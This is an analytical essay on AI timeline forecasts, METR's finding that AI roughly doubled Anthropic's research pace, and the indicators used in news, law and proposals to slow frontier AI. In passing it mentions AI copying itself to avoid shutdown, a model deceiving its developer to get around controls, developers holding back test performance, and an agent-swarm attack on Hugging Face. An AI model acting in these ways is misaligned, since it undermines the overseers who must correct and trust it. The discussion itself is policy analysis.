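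The group also compares events with its own scenario. In August, it judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Uplift was furthest behind the scenario, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

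On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes them as also giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

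New evidence caused most of this change, but a new indicator also contributed. August's grade combined several measures, including benchmarks and public interest in AI. The November figure comes from METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at one company, Anthropic, including its work on unreleased models. A developer that doesn't release its best models could look slow by August's grade and fast by November's figure. Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and he asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one chart.

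### Which event, and under what conditions?

Other forecasts give dates decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions on a "weakly general" AI and a "first general AI system". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and other methods, including a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

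| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 2047 |
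| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The 2050 in the fourth row is the experts' median date if AGI arrives before 2100. Their median chance of that happening was 80%, so they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance reaches 50% at a later date.

Definitions clearly affect forecasts. The last two rows come from the same survey but differ by 69 years. Full automation requires employers to use the machines as well as developers to build them, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since few respondents can have meant that employers would wait seven decades to adopt machines that were better than any worker. Sarma and colleagues note that changing how a question is framed can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even with the same definition.

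But most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel must come from what the two groups expect AI to do, because definitions can't explain it. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That takes at least as much skill as beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet the project gives the milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel did answer before METR's report, and the project's forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. That assumption is substantial, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a global slowdown and several rivals have supported him. Even so, these differences can hardly account for a gap of more than 20 years.

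How much the definition affects a forecast also depends on what the forecaster expects. Someone who thinks AI researchers will quickly build better AI researchers expects all the events in the table to happen within a few years of one another, so the choice of event makes little difference to the date. The choice could change the date by decades for someone who expects each step to meet new obstacles in the real world.

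Economists more often forecast growth than a date. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the 4.6% of tasks that AI would profitably affect within ten years by an average saving of about 14% on those tasks, and concluded that productivity would rise by at most about 0.66% over the decade. The OECD's estimate for adoption so far, 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year, would add up to roughly 2–6% over ten years. Acemoglu's inputs describe early models and mostly easy tasks. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, his 4.6% figure could be right only if hardly anyone used it.

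### Does AI-run research speed itself up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the evidence that changed so many forecasts. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. It also estimated that the company's overall pace of progress had roughly doubled, and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, although Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had considered it a possible reason for Claude Mythos's strong results. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought neither could explain why it had lasted.

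Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence. The 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, also had a different cause.

One year of data at about double the old pace doesn't show what happens next, because it fits three different cases. In the first, the pace doubles again each time Anthropic makes as much progress as used to take two years. The first of these steps takes 12 months, the next takes six and the one after that three, so even an unlimited number of steps would fit into 24 months. In the second, each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the last one, so every step takes 12 months. Research still gets faster, but its pace never becomes infinite.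 In the third, AI has already taken over the work that was easy to hand over, and the pace may stay at double the old rate.

Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace plausibly due to AI. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. This disagreement isn't surprising, since the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends widely on both sides of 2.

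Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. The data include OpenAI's 80% horizon, which has grown slowly and fallen further behind the *AI 2027* forecast. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, so they underrepresent the messy work that AI does worst. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything comparable.

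Naam and METR could therefore both be right. Anthropic may be moving faster than its rivals, and its models' benchmark scores may be rising quickly, even though the models still fail too often to work unsupervised. METR found that people remained in control of Anthropic's research and that much of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's overall pace had only doubled. The staff may be exaggerating, or other parts of research may be slowing them down. If Anthropic published its agents' success rates by length of task, as OpenAI does, outsiders could compare the two companies on at least one measure.

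Researchers were divided before any of this evidence appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous researcher, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which could make them better informed, but they have chosen to work on the technology. The sample was probably skewed, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited didn't take part.

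### Evidence that rivals accept

People with opposing forecasts sometimes agree on a lot. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In late 2025, all five thought AI could match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also would not have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

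Neither outcome would therefore do much to settle their argument. When a benchmark reaches 98%, Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that it is a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test, and that beating people on programming problems doesn't mean replacing programmers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but by less, and it treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research.

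The five also agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". Their forecasts a year later make that agreement hard to sustain.

An indicator that would change the minds of both AI sceptics and people worried about AI is hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2023 with 11 people from each group, most of them forecasters with excellent records. After eight weeks, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic effects and most measures of capability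 were not strong candidates.

That study was about catastrophe, and timelines may be easier to test. In early 2025, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast scenario and listed signs that would distinguish them. On the fast path, he expected to see nearly all of the signs by 2026. Here is how some of them look in late 2026:

| Sign of fast progress | Evidence |
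|---|---|
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Up 84% in a year at the four largest spenders |
| Superhuman scores on very hard tests | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Real use for longer and longer tasks | OpenAI's agents complete 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours |
| Success where no answer is clearly right | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful |
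| Use beyond early adopters | 25% of US firms |

The first two signs have appeared, the third has partly appeared, and the last two are much weaker. By Newman's standard, this counts against AGI arriving very soon, although he made an exception for slow adoption as long as it doesn't hold back AI development itself. He considered the speed-up of AI research the most important sign but doubted that outsiders could see it. In his *slow* scenario, AI already doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs, so a doubling needn't mean that the world is on the fast path.

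Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* describes Cotra's proposal for making that sign more visible. Companies would publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, whether or not they were releasing a model. If the pace of progress doubles, a model kept inside the company for six months conceals what would previously have been a year's progress. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal or government use.

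Cotra also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, and wants companies to run randomised trials on their own staff. Companies may object that such figures reveal too much. An industry-wide average would offer little anonymity because there are so few leading developers, and she doubts that a small government agency with confidential access could interpret the data fast enough. OpenAI has since taken a step towards disclosure. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity is hard to dispute and easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but it captures little of the effect of the later training that teaches models to reason and act as agents.

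### Which forecasts were too slow, and which too fast?

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody can say which forecasters are well calibrated. But simple trend lines can be checked, and METR's original one predicted too little growth. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months, as the original trend line predicted, it would have been about three hours in February 2026 and six in September. METR measured roughly 12 hours in February and a work week in September.

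Informed people underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic as well. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR reported about a 4% chance. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

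Forecasts of how society would respond to AI have more often predicted change too early. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, says didn't happen. The AI Futures Project says its scenario's biggest error was about public interest in AI. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen as far as the group can tell. Some forecasts were too late, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The US did so in 2022.

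The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have changed direction twice, but this is easy to miss because the event they forecast has also changed. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so it was never the whole team's best guess. The later dates in the table come from the joint essay, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (a Romanian report based on The Guardian), AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November update.

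| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland), 2031 (Larsen) |
| Late 2025 | AGI | 2030, 2035, 2033 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to learn from such a record. The group's first model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown obstacles. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better guess, so he again set his forecast later than the newer model's, though by less. Three months later, his median for a superhuman *researcher* had moved from around 2030 to 2027.

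## Which measures reach public debate and the law?

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and news sites in India and Argentina had covered it by the next day. Research on jobs or productivity rarely spreads that fast. The numbers that spread quickly are usually simple and frequently updated, and they come from organisations that have press offices and publish on the day they have something to announce.

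### How a number becomes news

A claim like "twice as fast" fits in a headline more easily than its qualifications do. The headline of Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) states that Anthropic's models now advance at double their earlier speed. The article adds that this applies to well-defined tasks and is very uncertain, but many people read only headlines. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) are nearly identical, probably because both used the same news agency's story.

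Companies supply much of the material for news coverage of AI. Baack and colleagues cite Nielsen's finding that this coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value. They also cite a more favourable study by Magalhães and Smit of newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that coverage presented AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open to dispute, and that journalists weren't necessarily adding to the hype. These findings can both be right, since a newspaper can doubt a company's predictions and still depend on it for numbers. Developers have their benchmark tables, however selective, ready on launch day, while independent tests may take weeks.

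Evidence about jobs and productivity comes later and needs more explanation. By the time most workplace studies appear, journalists have newer models to write about. The August 2026 payroll study was unusually quick, with data up to June, but readers can't make sense of its 19% gap without knowing which workers it compares.

The same fact can also get more or less attention depending on who presents it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October listed a delay of more than a month in training a new model among the risks for investors. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what seems to be the same delay in an essay about safety. This time the delay made headlines, including Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

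Lobbying also involves choosing which figures to present. Ray Perrault, who helped create Stanford's AI Index, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people who want more public funding have reason to show figures that suggest underinvestment. Others can choose figures that suggest investment is already ample.

### Is AI investment a bubble?

Investment is a bubble if investors are paying for future earnings that will never come. Sceptics point out that five large technology companies spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than their operations brought in, and that most firms that use AI report no effect on their earnings or productivity.

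Optimists cite revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have combined annualised revenue of roughly $135 billion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay otherwise critical of Anthropic, reports that the company has also had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has cited a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. That is much weaker evidence, because a potential market includes sales that a company may never make.

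A rough calculation shows why both sides can sound convincing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose 65% of that buys servers that last six years, as at Google, and the rest buys buildings that last 20. These assets would lose about $92 billion in value each year. The two developers' combined revenue exceeds that, though that revenue must also cover electricity and staff. After three years of spending at this rate, the yearly loss in value would be about $276 billion, twice the developers' current revenue.

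The comparison is crude because the four companies have other customers and use much of the equipment themselves. But it suggests that the two sides really disagree about how fast revenue will grow. Each can accept the other's current figures, because they describe different parts of the chain.

Better benchmark scores don't settle the argument either. Competition could pass most of the benefit on to customers through lower prices, in which case AI would be very useful and investors would still lose money.

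### Is progress accelerating?

People who think AI progress is accelerating usually cite Anthropic's version of the ECI, where METR found scores growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Estimates of the acceleration have also risen as newer models, some of them unreleased, entered the data. Zvi notes that the estimate was at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5.

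The sceptics' best evidence comes from METR's own checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

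Infobae reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the acceleration is about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. A daily user of coding agents reported in Tech Trenches that Anthropic's newest model was often the one to avoid during the year its progress supposedly doubled.

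These claims are partly compatible, because a company's models can improve faster on well-defined tasks while a customer's experience gets worse, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. But the two sides disagree about whether progress has sped up across the whole field. Epoch AI's public index still shows a straight line, and newer public models will eventually show whether Anthropic's unreleased ones were an early sign of a wider speed-up.

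The number 2 has received more attention than it deserves as a measure of how much AI speeds up research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling.

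### Experts and the public

Surveys show a large gap between experts' and the public's views of AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 1,013 American experts with 5,410 other adults. Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, before most of the models and incidents discussed here:

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
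| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public could disagree partly because they see different indicators. Experts see test scores improve every few months, while most other people see a chatbot, some fake videos and news about layoffs. The two groups disagree most about jobs, where the benefits experts expect have been slow to appear, and hardly at all about elections, where both have seen the same fakes.

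General distrust explains less of the difference between experts' and the public's views than one might expect, since experts have almost as little confidence in the companies. Differences in information can't fully explain it either. Male and female experts work in the same field, yet 63% of the men and only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts also earn their living from AI, so many of them have more to gain from it.

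The wording of the question matters too. In Pew's survey, which asked about the whole country, 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. But in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, which asked about people's own firms, employees were more optimistic about jobs than executives were. People may worry less about their own workplace than about everyone else's.

Experts also disagree about the speed of AI progress. Their median forecasts for human-level AI range from the next few years to around 2050, so the expert view depends on who counts as an expert. To test whether differences in information explain the disagreement, researchers could show random halves of both groups either benchmark results or employment data and see whether their views converged. If they didn't, values or interests would be the more likely explanation.

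### What laws count

Lawmakers have mostly chosen indicators of what goes into AI systems and what happens once they are in use. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users.

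California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same approach, and Illinois also combines compute with revenue.

| Indicator | Advantage | Way around it | Who it leaves out |
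|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can calculate it before a model is finished | More efficient training, copying a larger model's answers, more computation during use | People harmed by small models, such as those behind fake-image apps |
| Revenue | Auditors check it, and small firms avoid paperwork | Training with investors' money before selling anything | People harmed by a small company's model |
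| Serious incidents | It records events instead of guessing at them | Defining incidents narrowly, or not looking for them | People with small losses, or who don't know AI was involved |

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP this year, twice California's threshold. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could match it next year with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP and fall outside the law. After three years, an equally capable model would need only 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold too, and would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it covers many models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

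Incident reports measure harm more directly, but which harms they cover depends on how the law defines an incident. California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it could count only under the fourth, if at all. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination by hiring software, though someone would first have to discover it.

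The definition also matters if a law lets authorities stop a model. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If scammers used cloned voices to take $500 from each of a thousand pensioners, the total loss would be $500,000, far below the damage threshold.

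### Goodhart's law

Once an indicator has legal consequences, people have a reason to change its value without changing what it measures. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the government funded schools by the number of coats on their pegs, schools would hang up extra coats without enrolling more pupils.

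Companies can manipulate legal indicators as well as benchmarks, the usual example in AI. A developer just above a compute threshold could train a little less to get under it, then let the model reason longer when it answers to compensate. A company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason to monitor less. Revenue is probably the hardest of the three to manipulate, because few companies would turn down sales to avoid safety paperwork.

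Companies can also game written reports. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. He worries that companies will write one document for the law and follow another. A rule is harder to game if it uses several indicators and lets regulators act on other evidence, as the EU's does. However, this also makes the regulator's decisions harder for companies to predict.

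### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed it. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

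Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories want an agreement. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each may keep racing even if all would prefer to slow down.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued for slowing the improvement of AI's capabilities because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally with authoritarian states. He thought earlier calls for a pause were premature because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

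In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in Japanese. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, he wants safety standards that rise with a model's capability, and a wait of about 60–90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Authorities could extend the wait and block the training or use of models that do not meet the standards. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait and has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January.

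The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Trump objected that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The strongest version of this argument is that a slowdown would restrain only those who comply, so the US could lose its lead without making the world safer. Amodei shares part of this concern and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

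Other critics think the proposals do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace, especially when the company asking for a slowdown is winning the race. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would burden a smaller challenger.

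Khanal and colleagues, whom Baack and colleagues cite, argue that large technology companies influence policy by drawing attention to problems, offering solutions and shaping political institutions. Amodei's campaign fits that description. This is a good reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

### Which measure of pace?

An agreement to slow AI development needs a number or an event that outsiders can check. Training compute seems to qualify because it requires chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. But limiting its growth might not have affected Anthropic's acceleration, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

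A capability index measures pace more directly, but its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, which would make it a poor basis for stopping a company's research. Developers could also hold back their models' performance on the tests. Release dates are easy to observe, but a company can delay a release without slowing its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

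A waiting period is easier to verify because it depends on dates and computer logs. How much it slows research depends on how often new models arrive. The table shows the largest possible reduction in pace, assuming that the wait adds its full length to each cycle:

| Time between models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Six months | 7% | 25% | 33% |

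The shorter interval is plausible, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger a wait. To prevent this, the law would need to count all improvements since the last wait, which would again require the disputed capability index. Safety research would be exempt, so someone would also have to decide which experiments qualify.

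Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to check all this. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic could verify its delay, and that the company hasn't said who, if anyone, will check its 14-day wait. METR's investigation used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and found an acceleration that public data didn't show. But it took 11 weeks, about as long as the waiting period Amodei proposes. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, also accepts that the company's redactions make its findings harder for others to check.

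A regulator with a legal right to the same data could check the evidence confidentially, without needing an invitation from the company. Zvi reports that companies have so far not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Access would be even harder to arrange across borders. To answer Trump's objection, inspectors would need to read Chinese developers' logs, and China would presumably demand the same access to American developers' logs.
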